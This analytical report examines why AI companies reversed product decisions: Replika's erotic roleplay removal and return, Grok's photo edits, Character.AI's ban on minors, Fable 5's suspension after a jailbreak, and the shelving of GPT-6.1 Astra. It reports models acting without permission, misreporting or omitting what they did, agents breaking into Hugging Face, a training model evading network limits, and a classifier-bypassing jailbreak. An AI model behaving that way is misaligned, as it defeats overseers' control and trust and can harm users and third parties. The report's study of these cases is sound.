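Replika gives each user a virtual character to name, dress and talk to. Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's chief executive, had earlier built a chatbot from a dead friend's messages. Basic conversation is free. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists the subscription price as $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Subscribers could make the character their partner or spouse and have erotic roleplay with it, in which the user and the chatbot take turns writing a sexual scene. Roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their character.

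Luka advertised Replika's erotic features on social media, offering flirting, roleplay and "NSFW pics". For some subscribers, erotic roleplay became part of a long relationship with their chatbot. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023), a copy of a Reuters report, describes a man named Butterworth who had spent three years with a character called Lily Rose. They began as friends, moved on to erotic roleplay and eventually "married" in the app. Lily Rose sometimes sent him nearly nude "selfies".

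Other users found the same behavior repellent. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of user complaints about Replika, counted 23 about roleplay, 2.9% of those analyzed. The main worry was misuse involving minors, and some complaints described sexual scenes that continued after a user had disclosed being underage. Others thought the chatbot's affection was a trick to sell them the premium plan. In January 2023, Vice reported that some users' once-helpful companions had become "unbearably sexually aggressive".

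Luka had two groups of dissatisfied users before it removed erotic roleplay. One group later gathered on Reddit to demand the feature's return, while the other left bad reviews in the app stores, where the Italian regulator read them.

### The split from OpenAI

Luka once depended on OpenAI's GPT-3 for Replika, which in 2020 was among the first products to use the model after OpenAI began offering it through its API. The two companies later stopped working together. In 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content, a rule it later planned to relax.

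Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI at the time, described the decision in the New York Times in October 2025. It came after players of a text adventure game built on OpenAI's model were found to be using it for sexual fantasies, some involving children. One analysis classed more than 30% of the players' conversations as explicitly lewd. He wrote that staff were also worried about users who seemed intensely attached to chatbots, especially those with mental health problems. The game was not Replika, and it is unclear how much erotic roleplay contributed to OpenAI's split from Luka.

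Luka's split from OpenAI mattered in 2023 because Luka was by then designing its own models, as it told the Italian regulator that March. A model supplier's content ban applies to every product built on its models, and those products' users have no account with the supplier to cancel. If Replika had still run on OpenAI's models, Luka could not have restored erotic roleplay without breaking OpenAI's rules, however many subscribers complained.

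### The Italian order and the removal

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of Replika users in Italy. This amounted to a ban, because a chatbot can't work without processing what people type. The Garante explained in its *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) that it had acted on press reports of tests of the app. It had then confirmed that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. The app did nothing if a user said they were underage, and it gave replies that were plainly unsuitable for children and vulnerable adults.

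The Garante also pointed out that the age rules for Replika were inconsistent. The app stores rated it for people over 17, but its terms of service barred only children under 13 and let older minors use it with a parent's permission. The privacy policy said almost nothing about how Luka used children's data. The Garante added that Replika's promise to improve people's mood could increase the risk to fragile users.

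The ban took effect as soon as Luka received the order. Luka then had 20 days to tell the Garante what it had done, though some accounts describe this as a deadline to comply or pay a fine. The order did not require Luka to remove erotic roleplay, in Italy or anywhere else.

Vice reported that users began complaining shortly after the Garante announced the order. Characters that used to join in erotic roleplay now refused, often with the words "let's change the subject". The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* adds that the filter sometimes interrupted affectionate conversations that weren't erotic. The filter also seems to have affected people on the free plan, who had never had erotic roleplay. Some of them said their character's personality had changed.

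Luka gave no warning of the change. It published no patch notes, and Kuyda's most recent update to users had covered only technical improvements to the model, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artists memorial*. About a week later, the administrator of a Facebook group said that Luka had confirmed the end of erotic chat, according to *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users*. On 12 February, Kuyda wrote that the filters were "here to stay" and necessary for safety, in a statement quoted in giovanh's *Replika your money or your wife* (2023). Some subscribers reported receiving refunds, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

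The removal restricted Replika for everyone and made it less pleasing to many paying users. It benefited people who had received unwanted advances and any minors who had reached the sexual content. Luka also reduced its legal risk, but it took away a feature that it had advertised and that customers had already bought, in some cases for life.

### What caused the removal

De Freitas and colleagues write that Luka removed the feature in response to the Italian order. The timing fits, and the possible fine was a serious threat to a company of Luka's size. The Garante could fine Luka up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher, under European data protection law. Reuters put Replika's paying subscribers at 250,000, which would have brought in about $17.5 million a year if they all paid annually and about $60 million if they all paid monthly. The maximum fine, about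 $21.5 million, would have equaled at least a third of that income and possibly all of it.

Luka had already blocked access to Replika from Italy, through both the app and the website, so it didn't need the new worldwide filter to comply with the Italian order. Kuyda told Reuters that neither the Italian ban nor pressure from investors had prompted the change. She said she had wanted to set safety and ethical standards before anyone forced her to.

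The Italian order might still have led to a global change, because a company without an establishment in the EU can face a separate case in every member state. Luka later told the Garante that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch regulator the lead authority for the whole EU, but the Garante found no evidence of a Dutch office. A manager reading the order in February 2023 could reasonably have expected other countries to follow Italy, and removing the sexual content everywhere was the simplest way to prepare for that. No published document shows that anyone at Luka reasoned this way.

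Luka's letters to the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, are the best evidence of which changes it was willing to link to the regulator's order, because lying in them would have been risky. *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) summarizes the letters. On 3 March 2023, Luka wrote that it was improving its moderation of inappropriate content as part of its response to the order. On 31 March, its list of measures taken included limiting sexual conversations to people who were already users on 1 February.

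Luka told the press that the change had nothing to do with Italy, but told the Italian regulator that its limits on sexual content were part of its response. Both statements served Luka's interests. The first made its founder look principled rather than frightened, and the second presented a recent change as compliance while Luka was asking the regulator to lift its ban. The letters don't quite contradict Kuyda, since she was explaining the original removal and the letter of 31 March described the narrower limit that replaced it.

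It is unclear when Luka began preparing the change. Giovanh, a blogger who reconstructed the events that March, says Replika began filtering conversations in January, before the order. That would support Kuyda, but the filtering he describes could have been a limited response to the complaints about aggressive chatbots. The speed of the change doesn't show that Luka prepared it in advance either, because Luka could have made it within a day or two of receiving the order by extending an existing filter. In May 2023 Luka told the Garante that it already had filters that detected words and patterns linked to harmful subjects, such as self-harm, and made the model respond appropriately, for example by changing the subject. Users who tried erotic roleplay in February got much the same response.

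Kuyda's safety explanation has some support. The January complaints were real, and Business Insider (2023) notes that she had previously said she never meant Replika to be an "adult toy" and that only a small portion of people used it that way. But Luka had charged for erotic roleplay and advertised it until shortly before she decided it was unsafe, and a few weeks later Luka restored it to some of the users who had lost it. Concern about safety can explain why managers wanted a change, but not why they made it suddenly and without warning in early February.

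Investors may have influenced the removal, since many venture capital funds avoid pornography. Reuters reported that a rival, Character.AI, had raised more than $200 million soon after removing pornographic content. But there is no direct evidence that Luka's investors asked for the removal, and Kuyda denied that they had.

The case that pressure from app stores or payment firms caused the removal is weaker still. Apple forbids overtly pornographic apps, and card companies treat adult businesses as high-risk customers, so both could have hurt Luka badly. But neither is reported to have threatened it. Luka also restored the feature in March to customers who used the same app stores and cards, which would have been reckless if either had just given it an ultimatum.

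Most likely, bad publicity in January had already led Luka to tighten its filters, and the Italian order then led it to remove erotic roleplay abruptly and completely. The evidence for the publicity's role is a personal blog and the timing of Vice's report, while the order's role has stronger support that is still mostly timing. The only users who contributed to the removal were those who had complained about sexual content in app store reviews, which the Garante cited in its order.

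### Why only existing customers got it back

On Friday 24 March, Kuyda announced that anyone who had signed up before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version of Replika. Vice and *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, a Reuters report carried by Inquirer, describe this as the return of erotic roleplay. Kuyda wrote that the only way to make up for users' loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

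Replika let users with existing accounts choose whether to roll back, whereas OpenAI's April 2025 rollback replaced the model for everyone. Replika's rollback made the app less restricted and more pleasing for those users, but it was not available to new customers.

Luka was less clear about what it had restored. Kuyda told Business Insider that the company was bringing "version history" to existing users only, and that Replika would still not support erotic content because that wasn't the app's focus. On 30 March, Business Insider corrected its article, saying it had been wrong to report that Luka had restored erotic roleplay. But in its letter to the Garante the next day, Luka wrote that it had limited sexual conversations to users active on 1 February. Those users could therefore have them, so the article's first version seems to have been closer to the truth. Luka could argue that it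 only offered an old version in which erotic roleplay still worked and had no plans to develop the feature further, but few readers would have understood that from Kuyda's statement.

There is much stronger evidence that the users' protest caused the return than that the Italian order caused the removal. On 12 February, Kuyda called the filters permanent. Less than six weeks later she changed course and cited users' stories of loss as her reason. She was under no other known pressure to restore the content. The Italian ban was still in force, and restoring sexual content could only have made it harder to lift.

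Refunds also gave Luka a financial reason to restore erotic roleplay. In De Freitas and colleagues' collection of posts on Replika's Reddit forums, only 3 posts mentioned a refund between 1 January and 2 February, compared with 321 from 3 to 28 February. Nobody outside the company knows how many people asked for their money back or how much Luka repaid, but someone who had just paid $299.99 for life had a strong case for a refund. Luka also relied on word of mouth for most of its new customers, so users who felt cheated could damage it both by leaving and by telling others why.

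This explains why Luka restored erotic roleplay only for existing customers. They had paid for it and lost it, while people who joined in March had never had it in Replika and could not demand it back. By excluding new users, Luka could appease the people who were angry, tell the Garante that it was limiting sexual content, and let the number of people with access shrink over time without removing the feature from anyone again.

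Letting only earlier users return to sexual conversations made little sense as a way to protect children. According to the Garante, Replika did not check anyone's age at registration before 2 February. The rule therefore restored access for people who had joined without a check, while shutting out new users, who had to give a date of birth showing that they were adults. Luka argued that adult content was behind a paywall, which does keep out many children, but it is hard to see why someone who paid in January would be more likely to be an adult than someone who paid in April. The rule fits an attempt to satisfy customers much better than an attempt to protect minors.

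### What researchers found about users' reactions

De Freitas and colleagues studied the removal by collecting all 12,793 posts that 3,784 users wrote in January and February 2023 on Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. They classified the posts with language models trained to detect sentiment and compared those from before and after 3 February. Posts per day rose from 93 to 374, and negative posts per day from 23 to 141. The negative share rose from about 25% to 38%, while the positive share fell from about 26% to 16%.

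The researchers checked whether the mood of posts might have worsened without the update. It barely changed at the same time of year in 2022, and it didn't worsen after another Replika update in June 2023. They also read 100 posts that the software had classed as sad. Only 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described losing their Replika altogether.

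After the update, the share of posts that mentioned a mental health problem rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. *Alignment Is Not Enough* correctly describes this as a "statistically significant five-fold increase", but the count rose from only 4 posts to 63. Software found these posts by looking for phrases such as "I feel alone", which people can use lightly. When the researchers read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects, 34 explicitly described a struggle and 32 blamed the changes to Replika. Some people plainly suffered a good deal, but the study can't show how many of Replika's users did. The people who posted were a tiny fraction of the 2.5 million active users the researchers cite.

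The study divides its posts at 3 February, when users began to notice the filter but also learned about the Italian ban, so some of the anger and fear may have been about the ban. If giovanh is right that filtering began in January, the "before" period already included some unhappy users, and the study understates the effect. The posts end on 28 February, so they can't show whether people recovered when their companions returned in March.

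*Alignment Is Not Enough* presents the rise in mental health posts as part of the "first causal evidence" that changing an app can harm people. But De Freitas and colleagues write that the Reddit study can't establish cause, and they ran a separate experiment that could. They asked 320 AI companion users to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had become cold and rejected attempts to spend time together, and the others read that it hadn't changed. Half of each group also read that users could go back to the old version.

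| Imagined update | Mourning, no way back | Mourning, with a way back |
|---|---|---|
| The companion becomes cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |
| The companion does not change | 8.5 | 16.2 |

A cold companion caused much more mourning than an unchanged one. The chance to return to the earlier version reduced mourning by about 12 points out of 100, far from eliminating it. Oddly, offering a way back from an update that had changed nothing increased mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. The experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Reddit posts, but the loss was imagined, and people may misjudge how they would feel, in either direction.

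In another experiment, 302 people imagined updates that made their companion more capable. Better language skills raised mourning scores from 13.9 to 21.4. When the companion could also talk to thousands of other people and be "deeply in love" with more than 600 of them, the score reached 40.0, even though participants agreed that this companion was technically better. A company can therefore hurt its users without removing any features, which supports Naito's worry that attached users will experience any change to a model as a loss.

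Two surveys measured how attached Replika's users were. In the first, 101 users recruited on Reddit rated their relationship with Replika as closer and more satisfying than their relationship with a close friend, but less so than with a close family member. In the second, 120 users imagined losing various things forever. They expected to mourn Replika (64 out of 100) more than a favorite brand (47) and less than a pet (75). They expected to be about as disappointed to lose a favorite app as to lose Replika, which suggests that grief rather than inconvenience set Replika apart. Kuyda helped post the second survey on Replika's official channels. The researchers concede that recruiting there and on Reddit may have drawn unusually loyal users, so the results may not represent the average person who tries the app.

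This attachment existed well before the update. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes a study by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts written between 2017 and 2021. In those posts, some users showed emotional dependence similar to that in dysfunctional human relationships. People turned to Replika for comfort when distressed and told it secrets they had told nobody else.

Ciriello, Hannon and colleagues (2024) describe three conflicts in Replika in *Ethical Tensions in Human-AI Companionship*, a qualitative study of the product. An AI companion can relieve loneliness while drawing people further away from others. It promises users freedom while the company controls what it does. And the features that make it useful and profitable may be ones the company should not sell. The study doesn't measure how common these conflicts are, but the second fits what happened in February 2023.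 Users could choose their companion's name, clothes and relationship to them, then discovered that Luka could change its character overnight.

The findings can support opposite conclusions about what Luka should have done. De Freitas and colleagues advise companies to avoid changes that make a companion seem like a different person, and to let users return to an earlier version if they do make such changes. They also suggest that regulators require such companies to explain how they will prevent harm to strongly attached users. On this view, Luka's mistake was removing the feature. But the same evidence suggests that Luka should have been much more careful about selling sexual intimacy to people likely to become dependent on it, since any later attempt to make the product safer would hurt them.

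The studies don't show which of these views is right, because none of them compares the harm of losing erotic roleplay with the harm of continuing it. The researchers could study the loss because it happened to everyone at once and produced thousands of posts. Any harm from the feature would have built up slowly, in private conversations, and partly among minors who had good reason not to post about it. It is reasonably clear that Luka could have caused less pain by giving notice and explaining its reasons. Users of GPT-4o made the same argument about that model's removal.

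### The Italian case since 2023

In June 2023 Luka offered to prevent all sexual conversations in Italy if the Garante let it return. It proposed a free version and a paid one with romantic but not sexual content, and argued that taking card details would serve as an extra age check. On 22 June the Garante agreed to suspend its ban if Luka met several conditions. Luka had to show Italian users a clear privacy policy, check ages on every registration page, and stop minors who failed the check from immediately entering a different date of birth. Before reopening, it also had to submit plans for keeping minors out and for letting users report inappropriate replies.

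Each of these steps restricted Replika further, mainly to protect children. None of the Garante's conditions dealt with erotic roleplay between adults. Luka had volunteered that restriction itself, so Italian adults, who had lost Replika altogether in February, could not expect to regain the erotic roleplay that existing customers elsewhere had got back in March.

The Garante finished its investigation on 10 April 2025. It ruled that, on the date of its original order, Luka had broken European law by failing to state a legal basis for its uses of personal data, giving users inadequate information, and taking no measures to keep children out. The Garante did not accept Luka's claim that the app already blocked under-18s before the order. In May it announced a €5 million fine in a press release, *AI* (2025), and opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

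Some of the safeguards Luka had introduced since 2023 did not work well. The Garante's technical staff found that a child could register with a false date of birth, correct it afterwards in the profile settings and keep using the app. The 24-hour wait after a failed age check did not apply to someone browsing in private mode. Luka had also promised to detect minors from the way they wrote, but the system asked users to confirm their age only when they said unambiguously that they were under 18. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix these faults and the remaining ones in its privacy policy.

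Luka appealed, and the law firm CMS still listed the fine as under appeal in July 2026. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the Garante's order against OpenAI on jurisdictional grounds, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law (ADVANT Nctm, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). That ruling may encourage Luka, which has also disputed the Garante's jurisdiction. Luka's argument is weaker, however, because the Garante says that Luka never named its supposed Dutch company or supplied any document showing that the company existed. If the court accepted the argument anyway, Luka could escape the fine without a judge deciding whether it had done enough to protect children.

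## Reversals brought about by regulators, lawsuits and safety tests

Replika took a feature away from paying customers in the same week that an Italian regulator acted against the app, then restored it because they protested. In the next four cases, most of the pressure came from officials and grieving families, and safety tests played a part in the last two. Paying users had not asked for these changes, and many disliked them.

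### Grok's edits of real people's photographs

In late December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added a button to its social network X that let people use the Grok chatbot to edit pictures other users had posted. Users soon began using it in public replies to show women in bikinis or underwear without their consent. Some of the pictures showed children.

X restricted the feature in two steps, five days apart.

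| January 2026 | Governments and regulators | X |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, demands an explanation | |
| 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok | |
| 9 | | Limits Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 | Indonesia, then Malaysia, block Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | Blocks edits that put real people in revealing clothing, for subscribers too |

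By 9 January several governments had sent X questions and warnings, but no country had cut off access to Grok. That day X limited the feature to paying users, though free users could still edit pictures in Grok's separate app. The British prime minister's office called the change insulting to victims because it made creating unlawful images a premium service. X later argued that payment helps hold abusers accountable. That is partly true, since a bank card is easier to trace than an anonymous account, but the tracing happens after the picture is public.

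The block of 14 January is easier to connect to government pressure. Two countries had just cut off access to Grok, and Ofcom's investigation could end in a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The best evidence is in X's announcement. X stopped the Grok account worldwide from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, but it stopped Grok from generating new pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear only where that is illegal. If X had changed its mind about such pictures, it would not have needed to make the second restriction depend on local law.

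The block probably cost xAI little in sales. The company had announced a $20 billion funding round on 6 January, while the pictures were spreading, so investors were not obviously worried. The investigations were a bigger problem, and the block did not end them. The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January, and French investigators searched X's Paris offices in early February. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access after X gave them assurances about its safeguards.

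### Character.AI's end to open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, many of them invented by other users. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that by 25 November users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, in which they could talk freely with a character about any subject. Until then, it limited their open-ended chat to two hours a day. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

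Character.AI's users had long campaigned against its filter on sexual content. Their petitions collected many thousands of signatures, but the company kept the filter. So it had shown that it could ignore a large and persistent protest when giving in would have created other risks.

The lawsuits from families were harder for Character.AI to ignore. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become intensely attached to one of its chatbots. The following May a federal judge let most of her case go ahead. More families sued in September 2025, and that month the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protect children. California enacted a law on companion chatbots on 13 October. On 28 October, the day before the announcement, two US senators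 introduced a bill to bar minors from AI companions altogether.

The lawsuits are the most likely main cause of Character.AI's decision. They had been running for a year, and every month in which the company kept offering teenagers the same product could have added plaintiffs. Families had also gone on suing after the company tried milder remedies, including a separate model for teenagers in December 2024. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators, not the lawsuits, but a defendant would hardly credit the lawsuits against it. The regulators were asking about the same harm, so nobody can separate their effect from that of the lawsuits without internal documents. The Senate bill can't have caused the decision, because a company doesn't plan age checks and a month-long phase-out overnight. At most, it affected the date of the announcement.

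Character.AI gave up fairly little business with the ban. Minors made up less than a tenth of its users, according to the ages people gave when they signed up, though some teenagers lie about their age. Teenagers also have less money to spend on subscriptions. The ban could limit future claims but did not resolve existing ones. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o for months after similar lawsuits, whereas Character.AI withdrew the disputed product from all minors.

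### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched both off three days later. They share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was released to the public with filters meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks.

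According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

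Anthropic cut off all users worldwide, although the government had not told it to cut off Americans. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

Reports differ on how long the suspension lasted. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives two weeks, while *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (The Next Web) gives roughly three. The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, after 19 days without it.

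#### What set off the order

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic doesn't explain how the report reached the government.

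From the start, Anthropic complied with the order while arguing that it was a mistake. On 12 June it complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and wrote that the vulnerabilities were minor, already known, and easy for other public models to find. By 30 June it had tested several less capable models, including some from competitors, and they found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had not mentioned exploit code on 12 June, which made the report sound slightly milder than it was.

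Anthropic's filters are smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that check requests and answers for signs of a cyberattack. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, such as some routine security work, so that a user who gets slightly past the filter is still likely to receive only harmless help. It calls this buffer a safety margin, and had made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon method got into this margin but not past it. A universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of harmful abilities, would be far more serious, and nobody had found one by 30 June.

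If a small model can write the same code, the code in the report gave attackers nothing new. But the comparison doesn't show what an expert could have got from Fable 5 by using the same trick on a harder target. An official who knew that Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5 had some reason to worry about that, because Anthropic called Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

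Export controls were an odd tool for the problem because they divide users by nationality, and a jailbreak works equally well for an American. If the safeguards were too weak, the sensible order would have required stronger ones or limited access to vetted users of any nationality. The government probably used the power it already had, since Anthropic was asking in the same statement for a statutory process for officials to block unsafe releases.

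#### What changed before the return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the other model, but its users were known. Four days later the controls on both models ended.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to target the behavior in Amazon's report, and the company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it stops a request, Fable 5's users get a notice and an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, fast reports of serious jailbreaks, dedicated staff, and computing power for official testing.

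The Next Web reports that the Commerce Department dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to the security commitments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also written to the company on 26 June about the progress of their negotiations and its willingness to work on testing standards. The commitments therefore seem to have mattered at least as much as the classifier. Anthropic's account indirectly supports this. According to the company, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier can't have removed a grave danger, though it gave both sides a specific fix to point to.

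Part of the difficulty was that the two sides had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The measure would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score near zero on the first criterion. The government might have disputed the other scores, but both sides would at least have been using the same criteria.

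The settlement left developers with a new classifier that, Anthropic admits, flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. IBTimes UK's *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid* quotes one developer who was "happy, but mostly disappointed" with what he called a weaker version. BridgeMind, a benchmarking group, reported that Fable 5's debugging score had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9 and its refactoring score (for reorganizing existing code) from 73.6 to 38.4. The group blamed the classifier for sending too many tasks to Opus 4.8.

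Nobody has verified BridgeMind's scores, and its explanation is hard to reconcile with the size of the drop. If Fable 5 did as well as before on the tasks it still answered, even a filter that passed every task to Opus 4.8 would lower the score only to Opus 4.8's level. Opus 4.8 would therefore have to score 25.9 or less on the debugging tasks, which seems low for the model Anthropic chose as a stand-in. BridgeMind may have counted each handover as a failure, or something else may have changed. The direction of the complaint matches what Anthropic admits, but the scores are weak evidence.

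No other case here has such clear evidence of cause. Anthropic named the order as its reason within hours, and a government official confirmed the letter. Although the company publicly disagreed with the order, it obeyed, which it had no reason to do unless it had to. Its losses are harder to estimate. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales of its newest model, but its other models stayed available, and some customers must have used those instead. The episode also placed lasting demands on its staff and computing power and left programmers annoyed. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which presumably counts everyone who could have opened it during its three days on the market.

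The affair began with a safety test, and there would have been no order without Amazon's report. But the test result alone would not have led Anthropic to withdraw the model, because the company considered this jailbreak minor and had written at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI said on Monday 28 September 2026 that it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (Rai, 2026). The company's own testers had raised safety concerns about the model. It was meant for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, where it would have handled complicated tasks with little supervision. The Wall Street Journal reported the story first and interviewed Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

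Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done. In some tests it continued without asking permission or gave an inaccurate account of its actions. It did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two safety evaluations that the Journal's report did not identify, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

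Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off in OpenAI's progress against what Jain called model laziness, the habit of giving up when a task gets difficult. A model that has learned to persist may also keep going when it should stop and ask. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when changes that each looked like an improvement combined to make GPT-4o flatter people.

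#### The case that the tests decided it

The release of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier is the best comparison. OpenAI began rolling it out on 3 September, although its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and the company had rated the model's cyber abilities as Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed that model too, in August, and had voluntarily told the White House. OpenAI was therefore already under heavy scrutiny with a dangerous model, and it still went ahead once it had strengthened its controls.

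OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model the company's most aligned and reports a new test, based on the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model will exceed its permitted scope when a task is very hard or impossible. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in almost half of its runs without the usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI had a successor that was worse at staying within scope. The UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than older models to make unauthorized attacks in the institute's own simulations, so OpenAI's test gave an incomplete picture. Still, OpenAI made the decision, and its own results had gone from good for GPT-6 Astra to bad for the successor.

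OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheaper model of the same generation, at about the time it shelved Astra. If OpenAI had mainly feared bad headlines, it would have had reason to hold back both. This is only modest evidence that the safety tests led it to shelve Astra, because Sol is less powerful and might have seemed a smaller risk whatever the tests had found.

#### The case that the price of release had already risen

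On 20 September, eight days before the announcement, a different OpenAI model, still in training and supposed to be offline, got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and halted training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models until it had better safeguards. Altman had also joined calls that month for slower development.

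That halt alone might have prevented an October release. GPT-6.1 Astra's selling point was that it could work on long tasks and use tools with little supervision. If the halt covered the model, as seems likely, OpenAI could not have finished testing it in time. OpenAI would also have had trouble explaining why it was selling the public a tool-using model that its own staff were not allowed to run with tools.

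An earlier launch suggests that bad test results had not always been enough to stop OpenAI from releasing a model. In November 2025 the company released GPT-5.1 Instant despite what it called slight regressions on mental health and emotional reliance. In September 2026 it described GPT-6.1 Astra's shortfall in similarly mild terms but held the model back. The comparison is rough, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how large Astra's regressions were, and a model that acts without permission can do damage that a chatbot can't. But the incidents of that summer, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company, had shown what that damage looked like and made a shortfall in staying within scope harder to accept.

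The government may also have made a release riskier for OpenAI. In June it had forced a rival's newest model, Fable 5, off the market three days after launch, over a flaw the rival considered minor. OpenAI had good reason to take this into account. No direct evidence shows that the order influenced the September decision, but such influence would help explain why OpenAI volunteered news of its August delay to the White House.

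OpenAI most likely withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the test results, which the earlier incidents made hard to overrule. One of those incidents, the Hugging Face attack, had also led OpenAI to build its evaluation of scope. If the model had passed, OpenAI would probably have released it once the halt ended. If the same results had come in a year without such incidents, OpenAI might well have released it with a note in the system card.

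Nothing outside OpenAI required it to act on its test results. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced its controls, but dropped that pledge in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe if others with weaker protections carried on. Axios wrote that OpenAI's August slowdown might be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

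#### What it cost, and what OpenAI released instead

OpenAI scrapped a model the day before its annual developer conference, where it would normally have something new to show. It released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, fairly quickly, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It had only recently resumed training after cutting off its models' internet access. If the scrapped model had come out in October, customers would have had a new top model between two and a half and seven weeks sooner. In the meantime they had GPT-6 Astra.

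IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the new model's API prices were also 20% below GPT-6 Astra's and that it scored higher on OpenAI's tests of professional work. The delay could still have hurt OpenAI in its competition with Anthropic for business customers. But shelving a model also earned the company some credit at a time when its safety record looked poor, so the scrutiny that made a release riskier also reduced the harm of delaying it.

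It is less clear whether OpenAI held GPT-6.2 Astra to the same standard. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter post by thezvi, quotes the system card, in which OpenAI reports that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Poor reporting was one of the two faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. Leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than misdescribing one's actions, and the new model's problem may have been much smaller. Without scores for GPT-6.1 Astra on the same tests, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the fault or became more willing to accept it. OpenAI had strong reasons to release a model, since it was raising money and Anthropic's stock market debut was a few days away.

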